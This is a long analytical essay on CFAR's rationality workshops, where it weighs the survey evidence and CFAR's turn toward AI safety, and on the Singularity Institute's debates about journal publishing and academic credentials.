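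CFAR tested this with a randomised trial in 2012. For its first short camps, it admitted 15 applicants at random and kept 17 others as a control group. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly risen. Emotional stability had improved (p = 0.002), as had general self-efficacy (p = 0.007), the tendency to see problems as solvable and oneself as able to solve them. Here p is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the camps had no effect. However, CFAR measured many outcomes on only 32 people, which, as Keys pointed out, makes false positives more likely and exaggerates the effects that do reach significance.

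A LessWrong reader who had been excited about the trial asked whether any result would lead CFAR to shut down. CFAR replied that it had never expected to learn much from the trial, and had asked a few people many questions to find out which were worth testing properly. This is a sensible use of a pilot only if a larger trial follows. CFAR had also interviewed people about intellectual topics before the camps and scored their answers for epistemic rationality. It dropped this measure because the scores proved unreliable, although it was the closest to what the argument about AI required.

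For its main study CFAR gave up the control group, because keeping willing applicants out for a year would have been expensive. Keys surveyed 196 people about a week before they attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, and 135 of them answered again about a year later. Some of his results:

| Measure | Effect size (d) | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning projects, foreseeing obstacles and finishing | 0.45 | Yes |
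| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often people find a technique that helps them | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| A reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Satisfaction with social life | 0.11 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The effect size d is the average change divided by the spread of people's scores before the workshop. With a d of 0.3, someone in the middle of the group would move to about the 62nd percentile. Of the 24 measures in Keys's full list, 13 improved significantly, whereas chance alone would have produced about one. So people's lives, or at least their descriptions of them, had probably changed.

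It is harder to say how much of the change the workshop caused, and Keys considered several other explanations. People who got nothing out of the workshop may have ignored the second survey. If none of the 61 missing people had changed, the effects would be about 69% as large, and the biggest would fall from 0.45 to 0.31. Participants might also have improved anyway as they got older, but those who answered after 15 months had improved no more than those who answered after six. Or they might have signed up at a low point and then recovered. Keys asked five colleagues whether people tended to arrive at a high or a low point, on a scale from −10 to 10. Their answers averaged 0.4, and all five stressed that they were guessing.

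Self-report is a bigger worry, because a workshop that teaches people to plan for obstacles also teaches them that "I plan for obstacles" is the right answer. Keys advised readers to put less weight on that item and on the one about emotions, which contributed to the two largest effects in the table. Income and working hours, which are harder to misreport in one's own favour, did not change. Keys was also surveying participants' friends, whose answers would have been a useful check.

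The study provides the least evidence about reasoning itself. Keys tested four kinds of error and gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, so that nobody saw it twice. On three of the four, the participants as a whole did not show the bias clearly enough for him to detect any reduction. He tested the fourth with a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she is not, married Jack is looking at her. Many people wrongly answer that nobody can tell.

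Before the workshop, 34% answered the puzzle correctly, and afterwards 43% did. With about 60 people in each group, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a gain of 26. In the experiment from which Keys took the puzzle, 14% had answered correctly. In a 2012 survey of LessWrong readers, most of whom had never been to a workshop, 46% did. The workshop scores look more like the result of a community attracting people who are good at such puzzles than of four days of teaching.

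In *Practical benefits of rationality LW census*, Keys analysed the 2013 LessWrong survey and found that people who took part in person reported more benefits, especially if they had friends in the community or had attended a workshop. Workshop alumni said they found a useful new technique every 81 days, and other readers every 154 days. Participants in his later study already reported one every 98 days before attending a workshop, so much of the gap in the survey may have existed before the workshops. Their rate did rise afterwards, to one every 59 days.

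### What participants said they gained

When CFAR asked workshop participants whether they were glad they had come, the average answer was 9.3 out of 10. A year after attending, Kuhn, who ran a student effective altruism group, said he had found the material on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, "pretty unhelpful". He did not think he had become much better at reasoning, except that he now had more time, energy and motivation for it. CFAR still quoted him in its fundraising because he also said the workshop had helped his group make awkward phone calls, run complicated events and greatly increase its presence on campus.

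By 2014, many alumni said that the main benefit was the other alumni. Keys's figures do not quite support this. Neither satisfaction with social life nor the number of people participants could turn to rose significantly, although the share in a romantic relationship did, from 58% to 67%. Perhaps the alumni had gained friends who mattered for their work or ideas, which his questions would not have measured.

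In May 2016 CFAR tried a measure closer to its purpose, surveying alumni and counting those whose expected impact on the world had increased because of their involvement with CFAR. *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a post by a critic, called for established psychological tests instead, and predicted that better thinking would raise conscientiousness and lower neuroticism. Keys had measured both, and both had moved in the predicted direction. But a person can become calmer and more diligent without becoming a better judge of arguments, so these tests would not have shown whether the workshops improved reasoning. Counting impact, for its part, requires someone to decide which careers count, and an organisation that believes in AI risk will tend to count a move into AI safety as a success.

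CFAR's *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (2017) describes one such move. Jessica Taylor came to a workshop in January 2015 expecting to do machine learning research at Google, which she hoped would have some effect on AI safety. She spent much of the workshop on her choice of career, using CFAR's techniques and talking to staff and other participants, and decided to work at MIRI. She joined in August and became the lead researcher on one of its two agendas. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, guessed that the agenda would probably not exist without her. If he was right, a single workshop affected a good part of MIRI's research. But Taylor already belonged to the Bay Area rationality community, so she might have ended up at MIRI anyway. The workshop also helped her choose between two jobs by giving her time and people to talk to, which is rather different from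 teaching a stranger to recognise the problem of AI safety.

### An open commitment to AI safety

In its early appeals, CFAR said it wanted to produce people who could solve the world's important problems, whichever those turned out to be. This is cause neutrality, which means choosing what to work on by how much good it would do, regardless of one's background or earlier loyalties. In *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (December 2016) announced a closer connection with one cause, AI safety. CFAR would help people reason more rigorously about AI safety but would not promote any existing view of the problem.

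Some of the responses appear under her follow-up post, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016). One donor planned to stop giving and argued that cause neutrality had protected CFAR's methods. Staff who worked and socialized mostly with people worried about AI, the donor said, would be tempted to find and teach only the kinds of reasoning that supported that worry. Another donor stopped giving and offered to fund a neutral replacement more generously than they had funded CFAR. Others worried that the new focus would attract fewer newcomers. A supporter thought this would be fine, and perhaps an improvement, if those who came were more relevant to AI safety.

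The first donor's objection is hard to answer because CFAR had no reliable test of epistemic rationality that could have shown whether its teaching was drifting. CFAR could still attract large funders. Open Philanthropy gave it $340,000 in May 2017 for a European summer programme, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

CFAR had leaned towards AI all along. Salamon (2025) wrote in *What's going on at CFAR?* that most donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. She had been frightened about AI throughout. At workshops she had paid most attention to guests who might do good safety research, give money or spread the culture, and she came to think this had left her too little interested in everyone else. The 2016 announcement therefore made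 public a priority that had already influenced whom she invited back.

### The workshops since 2020

Between 2012 and 2020, CFAR ran about 60 retreats of four days or more for about 1,900 guests. It then largely stopped. Salamon had come to believe that she and some of her colleagues had claimed more authority than they had earned, and had tried to do something to their guests without listening to them enough. Many staff had worked more than 60 hours a week, justifying the strain by their hope of helping with AI risk. She now thinks that when people defer to someone who promises a distant benefit, and try odd things with their minds as a result, they can become vulnerable to cult leaders.

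In September 2025 *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* announced that the workshops were returning, with fees of $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income. The post advised people with a history of mania or psychosis not to come, or to talk to their psychiatrist first. Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, replied that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He said some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first. He thought more than 95% of participants had not been affected, and he chose not to give details, so the charge was hard for outsiders to assess. Another commenter had found CFAR very helpful but thought the pressures of the group had often damaged people's thinking. If so, the training sometimes harmed the thinking it was supposed to improve, and Keys's surveys had no question that would have detected this.

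The November 2025 workshop was the first regular one since 2022, according to CFAR's updates. About two thirds of the material was old. The most popular activity, "Questing", took three and a half hours. In it, one person, the "hero", works for about ten minutes on anything they like while a "sidekick" helps as directed, and then they swap. The instructors now work part-time for hourly pay.

CFAR no longer aims to recruit people to AI safety. Salamon wrote that most of its techniques have never been tested in a randomised trial, and that she would rather close CFAR than go back to its old way of raising money. A second workshop followed near Austin in January 2026. In June, Kingsley and pregreene announced another in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, to be held in the San Francisco Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October.

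## The case for and against publishing in academic journals

By early 2011 the Singularity Institute had existed for more than ten years. Its staff had written for conferences and academic books but had published nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal. Luke Muehlhauser, who had just quit an IT job to write about Friendly AI and did not yet work at the institute, thought this was a mistake. Over the next fifteen months he changed his mind at least twice. He explained his reasons publicly each time, so his posts contain most of the arguments on both sides.

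### Five reasons to publish

In March 2011, in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, Muehlhauser reported that he had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines behave morally. He thought the field had still not caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking of about 2001. Staying out of journals had let the institute's staff work faster, since they did not have to read hundreds of mostly useless papers. It also meant that academics had never seen the ideas in a form they were likely to read. He gave five reasons to publish:

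1. Many donors know the difference between a conference paper and a journal article, and would find the institute more credible.
2. Its views would look less like those of a cult.
3. Staff could answer common questions, such as why nobody should simply program an AI to maximise human happiness, with a short paper instead of dozens of linked blog posts.
4. Able researchers who had never read Yudkowsky might make real progress on Friendly AI.
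5. Publishing would invite criticism, and some of it would be right.

Muehlhauser added the fifth reason after a commenter suggested it. The commenter thought criticism should be the main purpose of any publication, but Muehlhauser listed only the other four reasons when he summarised his post nine months later.

He had never published in a philosophy journal himself, so he also passed on advice he had collected from published authors. The easiest way, he said, was to be a respected academic or find a co-author who was one. Everyone else should read hundreds of articles to absorb the style, use the field's vocabulary, and explain how their paper relates to earlier work. They should then send a good third draft to the philosophers it discusses, who will probably reply because they get little attention. He recommended starting with less prestigious journals and working up to ones like *Minds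 and Machines*. Someone with brilliant ideas but no patience for the literature should find a partner who enjoys research.

Yudkowsky was not convinced. He had opened one of the papers Muehlhauser linked to, by the philosopher David Sobel, and given up after a couple of pages. He suggested that anyone who published in a philosophy journal would then have to write a separate essay for readers who actually wanted to understand the ideas. He saw the audience as the general public and competent AGI researchers, and wrote that "Philosophers are not the actual audience". Muehlhauser replied that those researchers read the journals he was recommending, and that Bostrom's journal papers were easy to follow. Yudkowsky agreed that Bostrom wrote clearly.

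The institute was also short of authors. Yudkowsky said that only he and Carl Shulman could write such papers, and he was busy with a book about rationality. The rationality-first route was therefore taking up the time of one of the institute's two potential authors.

### Translating an idea for philosophers

To show what a journal would require, Muehlhauser imagined rewriting one of the institute's best-known documents. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a Friendly AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, and then act where those wishes agreed. The paper defines several terms of its own and cites no other work.

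Yudkowsky started with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You guess box A, but the diamond is in box B. You decide to take A, but in a sense you want B, and Yudkowsky called this your "volition". Philosophers already called this an informed desire, meaning that you would want box B if you knew the facts.

| Yudkowsky's term | His example | Philosophers' term | What the translation can lose |
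|---|---|---|---|
| Volition | You ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B | Informed desire | Very little |
| Extrapolation | You learn where the diamond is and want box B | A change in what you want as a means | The idea that this and the next case are the same kind of correction |
| Extrapolation, again | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified at this if he hated less | A change in what you want as an end | The same |
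| Spread | There is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow | Uncertainty | The possibility that the answer depends on pure chance, so that there is nothing yet to know |
| Muddle | You will not want a banana if you get one, and will complain if you don't | Inconsistency or incoherence | The idea that muddle comes in degrees |

The most important correction concerns extrapolation. In the box example, you want the diamond for its own sake and box A only as a means to it, so learning which box holds the diamond changes only the means. But when Fred loses his hatred, what he wants for its own sake changes. Muehlhauser complained that Yudkowsky used one word for both kinds of change, although philosophers have good reasons to distinguish them. People don't generally mind being told which box holds the diamond, but letting a machine decide which of your desires you would keep if you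 became a better person is much more contentious.

Yudkowsky had an argument for treating the two alike. He suspected that if people could routinely edit their own minds, Fred's predictable regret over killing Steve would look much like his predictable regret over choosing box A. A journal would have allowed this argument but required him to draw the usual distinction first and then explain why it mattered less than philosophers thought. Muehlhauser later reported that Yudkowsky considered the distinction useful but had left it out because the paper did not go far into how to build such a system.

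Replacing "spread" and "muddle" with ordinary words is riskier, because Yudkowsky used the original terms as quantities. In his scheme, a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. A third quantity, "distance", which Muehlhauser did not translate, measures how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to their present self. All three count more heavily against a wish for the AI to act than against a wish for it to refrain, and if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI stops or calls a programmer. A philosopher who read only that some preferences are "uncertain" or "inconsistent" would miss these safeguards. However, an author could use the ordinary words and add the numbers. Yudkowsky also described the three quantities as ad hoc and expected to replace them.

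In return, translating Yudkowsky's proposal into philosophers' terms gives access to decades of argument about informed desires. In 1994, for example, Sobel argued that nobody could be fully informed about all the lives they might lead, because knowing what some lives are like from the inside requires ignorance of the others. If he is right, "if we knew more" may not pick out any single set of wishes. A LessWrong reader who looked up the philosophers' terms found that some of the objections they had come up with were standard objections to such theories. Yudkowsky had likewise reinvented parts of the theory. Muehlhauser had tried several times to read Yudkowsky's 2004 paper but got lost, partly because "extrapolation" has two meanings.

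A year later he carried out the translation with Louie Helm, a colleague at the institute. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) placed Yudkowsky's proposal in a family that philosophers call "ideal preference" or "full information" theories, and cited seven works on them published since 1979. It listed six advantages of extrapolating values and then a series of problems, such as whose values the AI should extrapolate, how far different people's values would converge, and whether any computer could do the calculation. Muehlhauser and Helm thought the condition about having grown up further together looked especially vulnerable. A specialist could start work on any of these problems without reading any blog posts. However, the paper's section on extrapolation has no equivalent of Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should listen more carefully for "no" than for "yes".

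Their chapter also shows how long an academic book takes. Someone suggested in February 2011 that Muehlhauser submit an abstract, as he recalled in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, and a preprint was online by the end of March 2012. The contents list of *The Singularity Hypothesis*, the volume the chapter was written for, pairs it with a commentary by another scholar, Jordi Vallverdú. So Muehlhauser and Helm received the criticism that Muehlhauser had predicted in his fifth reason.

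Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition eventually entered academic writing despite its unfamiliar name, although by 2014 it had Bostrom, an Oxford professor, to introduce it. The encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition* cites a part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with that title and a 2025 article in the journal *AI and Ethics* on aligning AI with "human volition".

### Second thoughts

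Muehlhauser moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2011, met the institute's staff and posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, which has only four points. Work on websites seemed to get more attention and have more impact than work in journals. Journal articles take a lot of time, money and expertise. Authors have to deal with biased reviewers and journals' aversion to novelty. Influencing established academics, as Shulman was doing, is easier than becoming one. When a reader asked for an argument as thorough as the one in March, Muehlhauser said he probably would not take the time.

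The readers supplied evidence for both sides. One had just read a doctoral dissertation from Rutgers, whose philosophy department was among the top-ranked in the world. Its introduction named three inspirations, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, and discussed Yudkowsky's at greatest length. Yudkowsky had published that work himself, so a philosopher could find and use it without a journal. But another reader found on Google Scholar that Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* had already overtaken his much older online tutorial on Bayes' theorem in citations. That comparison covers academic readers, not the wider audience included in the web traffic that Muehlhauser had in mind.

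The argument for influencing established academics is an argument for publishing through other people. One commenter pointed out that if Shulman was a co-author, the institute was publishing in journals after all. Muehlhauser replied that Shulman usually appeared only in the acknowledgements. The ideas were then published, but a reader who liked them would not necessarily learn that the institute existed.

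By December Muehlhauser was executive director and had made a fuller case against journals. He said that they delay publication by between four months and two years, and that most of an author's work comes after acceptance, when only polishing is left. He thought those "dozens and dozens and dozens of hours" should go into new ideas. Academics need journal articles to get tenure, but nobody at the institute was trying to get it. He concluded that the institute should publish mostly blog posts and working papers, and send something to a journal only when the extra effort and delay were small.

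He also estimated that staff had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written", with the thinking already done. He did not list them, so outsiders could not check whether the thinking was finished. But if the estimate was right, the institute's shortage of writers was a bigger problem than slow journals. If polishing a paper for a journal takes 100 hours, forty papers would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. That was a lot for such a small staff, though submitting only the best five or ten would have taken less time. Most of the papers had not even been drafted, so they would have needed a writer even as blog posts.

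A dissatisfied reader asked where the progress was if the institute was so focused on solving important problems in mathematics and computer science. The reader liked Yudkowsky's draft paper on decision theory but thought it needed tightening and that submitting it to a journal would help. Muehlhauser "couldn't agree more" that staff had to publish their research. He suspected that the lack of published research was many people's "true rejection", Yudkowsky's term for the objection that really keeps someone from agreeing. Muehlhauser was working on several papers, but only one, on open problems in Friendly AI, could count as significant research progress. He said the others had to come first because nobody had yet summarised even the basics well.

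### Discovery on a blog, a record in a journal

Muehlhauser and his critics often had different uses of a paper in mind. A paper can help people discover something, or it can record a discovery so that others can find and cite it. It can also persuade readers, help people with too much to read choose what to read, or earn its authors credit. Writing one may also force the authors to be clear. Speed matters a great deal for discovery but much less for the other uses.

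His main example of quick discovery was the Polymath Project. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician with a Fields Medal, invited anyone to help solve a hard problem in the comments on his blog. According to a book by Michael Nielsen that Muehlhauser read from in his December video, 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments in 37 days, totaling more than 170,000 words. Gowers announced that he was confident they had solved the problem, and said the project was like driving a car, while ordinary research was like pushing one.

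The problem was to find a simpler proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Take all the strings of a given length made of the digits 1, 2 and 3. A template such as 1x3x stands for the three strings you get by putting the same digit in place of each x, namely 1131, 1232 and 1333. If you choose any fixed fraction of the strings, however small, your selection will include all three strings from some template, provided the strings are long enough. Two mathematicians had proved this in 1991, but their methods did not show how long the strings had to be, according to the abstract for the Institute for Advanced Study's *Computer Science/Discrete Mathematics Seminar I*.

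Gowers began the Polymath Project with an exact statement that was already known to be true, and mathematicians agreed on what would count as a proof. He also gave participants a description of the problem, pointers to background material, and rules for working together, according to the Mathematical Association of America (2009). The institute had little of this to offer. Muehlhauser could name open problems, such as how an agent should make decisions when it can rewrite the part of itself that makes them, but he said staff had not written up the technical details because they lacked the people and the money. A similar project for Friendly AI would have required more formal writing first.

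Scientific American's *Project Polymath* reports that just six contributors did most of the work, all of them professional mathematicians already known in the field. An open blog can attract such people when its host has a Fields Medal and they already care about the problem, but the institute had neither advantage.

The mathematicians still wrote a paper. *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2009) appeared online in October 2009, about seven months after Gowers's announcement, and gives the first estimate of how long the strings have to be. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, published it in 2012. The three-year wait did the mathematicians little harm, because anyone could read the comments from the start and the paper once it was online. Someone who wants to use the theorem can now check and cite 45 journal pages instead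 of reading the comments, which would take more than eleven hours at 250 words a minute.

Muehlhauser compared Polymath with the slower work that had followed Yudkowsky's blog posts on decision theory. Unlike Polymath, that work had not led to a paper by December 2011. Polymath is good evidence for discussing new ideas on a blog and then writing them up properly.

### Papers for people who have too much to read

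In June 2012, after the institute had published many papers in a few months, a LessWrong writer argued that academic papers were a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI. The writer accepted that papers might bring prestige or grants, but objected that they take months to write and more months to appear, that journals often charge $30 or more for an article, and that hardly anyone outside a narrow specialism reads them. The writer could not remember ever being convinced of an informal philosophical argument by a paper. The main ideas about Friendly AI, the writer said, had come from conversations and mailing lists, and even science fiction had contributed more than academic papers had.

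Muehlhauser now defended publishing papers. He linked to both of his 2011 posts on the subject and said he no longer agreed with either. But he accepted much of the critic's argument about discovery. The day before, he had talked about Friendly AI for three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI alignment researcher. They had covered more than a 20-page paper could. Nobody was waiting for papers to advance the theory, and when he listed the institute's reasons for publishing them, he did not even think to include original research.

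Muehlhauser had five other reasons for publishing. Papers attracted some able people whom cheaper methods missed. They saved staff from explaining everything in person. They gave the institute credibility with people it cared about and showed that it could do serious research. They also made their authors write more clearly and connect their claims to the evidence. Muehlhauser and the critic disagreed less than their tone suggested, since the critic was mostly writing about discovery and Muehlhauser about the other benefits of publishing.

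He also addressed the drawbacks of journals. Staff put most papers online as soon as they finished them, so readers did not have to wait for the journal or pay for it. This avoids most of the delay he had complained about in December. As for revision, the critic knew of a graduate student's paper that had taken hundreds of hours over a full year to get published. Muehlhauser replied that students need particular journals for their careers and the institute did not. If a journal wanted 30 hours of changes that did not improve a paper, staff could send the paper elsewhere. But the most selective journals, which give a paper the most credibility, are the hardest to replace.

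Reviewers' dislike of novelty was a smaller problem than he had feared in April 2011. He said that plenty of journals were likely to accept the kind of paper the institute wrote, and some already had. He thought one magazine for computer scientists might reject an article he had written with Bostrom, because it was too philosophical and too short to answer all the common objections. A short paper on an unfamiliar subject has to skip steps, so a reviewer who objects to the gaps is not necessarily prejudiced against new ideas.

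Peer review is most useful as a filter, because academics have more to read than they can manage. In the March 2011 discussion, a commenter wondered why machine ethicists who saw the institute mentioned in *Time* magazine would not be curious enough to look it up. Muehlhauser thought they might well start reading the 2004 paper, but would soon stop because they would recognise a known type of theory and see no reply to the known objections.

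Some people use peer review as a very strict filter. Under the April 2011 post, a commenter paraphrased a speaker at a conference on science and scepticism, who saw no reason to treat unreviewed work differently from the ramblings of a notorious internet crank. Another commenter mentioned Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the shape of space, and only posted his papers online, in 2002 and 2003. A third pointed out that Perelman was not offered the prize for it until 2010, because the rules required a peer-reviewed version that had gone unchallenged for some years. The prize committee wanted this even though other mathematicians could judge the proof for themselves. A stranger writing about Friendly AI in 2011 had no proof to show, so readers had to rely on peer review even more.

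The June 2012 critic objected, with good reason, that people who refuse to read anything without peer review may be making an excuse, and would dismiss the institute even if it published. The critic was using the idea of the true rejection against Muehlhauser, who had used it six months earlier to argue for publishing. Neither had data on how such people responded when shown a peer-reviewed paper.

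There is slightly more evidence that academic books gave the subject credibility. The publisher's page for *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, quotes the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, who wrote in March 2013 that the singularity had finally become a "socially, philosophically, and scientifically acceptable topic". But the publisher chose the quotation to sell the book, and Hutter was hardly a sceptic whom the book had won over, since Muehlhauser had listed him among the leading AGI researchers two years earlier. The quotation also doesn't show how much publications impressed donors compared with doctorates and university posts.

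The argument that papers force clear writing rests mostly on experience. A commenter in April 2011 wrote that dealing with reviewers' criticisms tends to turn a pretty good paper into a really good one. Muehlhauser said he ignored some useless feedback on two chapters he had written for the Springer volume, but the rest made them significantly better. By contrast, he said, readers of the blog debate about AI between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson could interpret every other paragraph in five ways.

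His critic replied that staff could write well-organised blog posts with citations instead. But bloggers who are under no pressure to do this often don't. Even Yudkowsky's papers read like long blog posts. Looking up and citing the literature is also most of the work of writing an academic paper.

### The people who came through papers

Muehlhauser's claim about recruits mattered most for building a field. He was slowly surveying people who worked on reducing existential risk, and said that Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* or Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" had hugely influenced "a good chunk of them".

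Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" in 2003 in *Utilitas*, a journal of moral philosophy. He argued that so many people could live in the universe if civilisation spread beyond Earth that every delay in spreading prevents an enormous number of possible lives. But extinction would prevent all of them, so on a utilitarian view, which counts the total good, safety matters far more than speed. Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The paper gives readers a reason to work on existential risk in general, but they would need another argument to choose AI.

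Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) could provide that argument. It opens by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too early that they understand it. Yudkowsky announced it as "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to change their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to the chapter. At 38 printed pages, it took far less time to read than the Sequences, and it appeared in a book from Oxford University Press.

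When the critic asked who these recruits were, Muehlhauser named Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later made grants at Open Philanthropy, and Jason Matheny, who later ran a research agency for the US intelligence services. Both had come to existential risk through "Astronomical Waste". Muehlhauser said he did not yet have permission to share the other names. Beckstead and Matheny became influential, but neither was the kind of mathematician or computer scientist the institute most wanted. One commenter said he or she had become interested in AI partly through Bostrom's writings. Another already knew about the subject but found it much more interesting after reading Bostrom's papers, partly because they had passed peer review but mostly because they were clear, rigorous and self-contained.

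Muehlhauser's evidence was therefore four people and an unfinished survey, whose size and questions he did not give. He did not say how many people had come through LessWrong or through friends, so readers could not compare the routes. The critic's evidence was no better. The critic wrote that Salamon was the only one of the institute's directors and staff with an academic background, and that she had left her doctorate to work there. But an organisation that recruits through its own blog and summer programmes will naturally employ few academics.

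It is also unclear how much the journal or the publisher contributed. Bostrom's papers were free on his website, and Yudkowsky's draft of the AI chapter is dated 31 August 2006, two years before the book came out. A reader could have followed a blog link to any of these without noticing where it was published. To find out, Muehlhauser would have had to ask people where they first read the papers and whether they would have read them if the papers had looked like blog posts.

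## Doctorates, university posts and the judgement of funders

Many people look at the author's name and title before they decide whether to read a paper. Yudkowsky had no degree and no university post. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, posted in December 2008, he argued that getting a doctorate would not make people listen to him.

### Would a doctorate have changed anyone's mind?

Yudkowsky thought that most people reject an idea like superintelligence immediately, because it reminds them of science fiction or an end-of-the-world cult. They look for a reason only when someone asks for one, and his lack of a PhD is an easy one to give. He pointed out that nobody objected to his lack of a PhD when he wrote about human rationality. If he got one, he expected the same people to tell him to come back when he had tenure at a major university. He thought even tenure would not be enough, because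 people don't believe every Harvard professor who says something strange. He guessed that only a credential at about the level of a Nobel Prize would outweigh a stranger's first impression.

Horgan's online interview with Yudkowsky in 2008 went badly because Horgan assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had made the singularity famous.

Yudkowsky's example of someone who had followed the advice was Eric Drexler, who popularised molecular nanotechnology. Critics asked Drexler for technical details or told him to get a PhD, so he spent six years writing up the details and earned a PhD for it under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, none of those critics changed their minds about nanotechnology. But the commenter poke replied that chemists ignored Drexler's book because it did not explain how to synthesise the structures in it. If poke was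 right, a thesis on synthesis might have done more to persuade them.

Robin Hanson replied that people may not have a single true objection. How likely a claim seems can depend on several facts, including whether the speaker has a PhD and what people with PhDs concluded when they reviewed the claim. He also advised Yudkowsky to aim at experts who could endorse his work and build on it, because very few things convince ordinary people of anything unusual. This advice was a good answer to the Nobel Prize argument, which concerned listeners who knew neither Yudkowsky nor his subject, because someone trying to start a research field mostly needs to reach researchers.

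Other readers thought a doctorate would improve the ideas themselves. One described a science PhD as building detailed models, designing experiments to test them, and watching them fail nine times out of ten. This reader thought the experience made people less willing to make predictions far beyond their data, as believers in the singularity did, but that it was too late for Yudkowsky to benefit. A doctoral student in computer vision disagreed about the training. The student spent most days programming interfaces for sociologists who were annotating videos, and learned theory by reading at home. The value of the training seems to depend heavily on the supervisor.

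In a postscript, Yudkowsky did offer to write a thesis in analytic philosophy if a professor let him simply write and defend it. It would present a general mathematical theory of "Newcomblike" decision problems, which he said he had already worked out. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. Since the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes seems to gain you $1,000, but people who take only the closed box usually leave with a million.

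One reader told Yudkowsky that British and Australasian universities require only a thesis for a PhD, and suggested writing to the philosopher Alan Hájek at the Australian National University. Another warned that finding the right professor would take more than an occasional request on a blog. Yudkowsky said he was happy to take tests, including for a bachelor's degree, but would not spend two years sitting in a building for a piece of paper. He added that the theory would be hard to write up and that he might not get around to it without a PhD at stake. When LessWrong reposted the essay in December 2012 in its *Seq Rerun* series, a reader asked whether anyone had taken up the offer.

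### What a credential tells a busy reader

A credential is most useful to someone who cannot check the argument, and it is useful only if people with bad arguments find it harder to get. Suppose 100 people each have an alarming theory about AI, and ten of them are right. Five of those ten have a relevant doctorate, compared with nine of the other 90.

| | Right | Wrong | Share who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
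| Doctorate | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| No doctorate | 5 | 81 | 6% |
| Everyone | 10 | 90 | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how both Yudkowsky and his advisers could be right. Most of the people with doctorates are wrong, so a doctorate alone is not a good reason to believe them. But a professor who reads only their 14 papers will find half of the correct theories with about a seventh of the reading. A doctorate can therefore make people much more willing to read an argument without making them believe it. The professor will also miss five people who are right, and Yudkowsky saw himself as one of those people.

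The doctorate matters much less once the professor has read a paper and can judge it. A doctorate in the wrong subject also matters less. A thesis on Newcomb's problem would have shown that Yudkowsky could do original work in decision theory, but not that he understood how people build AI systems.

A later commenter argued that a PhD would not help Yudkowsky persuade people if they knew he had got it for that purpose. This would be true if a PhD had become something anyone could get by turning up for long enough, which is roughly what Yudkowsky thought. But if examiners reject weak theses, a PhD is evidence of ability whatever the student's motive.

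One reader suggested that people who told the institute's founder "Come back when you have a PhD" were predicting that he would change his mind while getting one. Another concluded that if doctoral study makes people less likely to believe in something, those who still believe in it afterwards provide stronger evidence for it. The views of supporters who went through graduate school could therefore be worth more to the institute than a degree for its founder.

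### Borrowing other people's standing

A commenter who had worked in sales suggested answering demands for a PhD by offering to put forward people with PhDs who believed the same thing. The Singularity Institute's staff could do this by writing with established academics, as Carl Shulman did with Nick Bostrom in a paper on how hard it would be to create AI, or by leaving some of the work to FHI. Before he ran the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser wrote that FHI could lend credibility to work on existential risk because it was part of Oxford, while the Singularity Institute was freer to do research that academics would find weird and to seek supporters in unusual ways. Bostrom said much the same a few weeks later.

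This arrangement used both organisations' strengths, and people could move between them. By 2012 FHI had hired Daniel Dewey, one of the Singularity Institute's research associates. But FHI's papers and awards were evidence only of FHI's competence, so a donor considering the Singularity Institute still had to judge the Institute's own staff.

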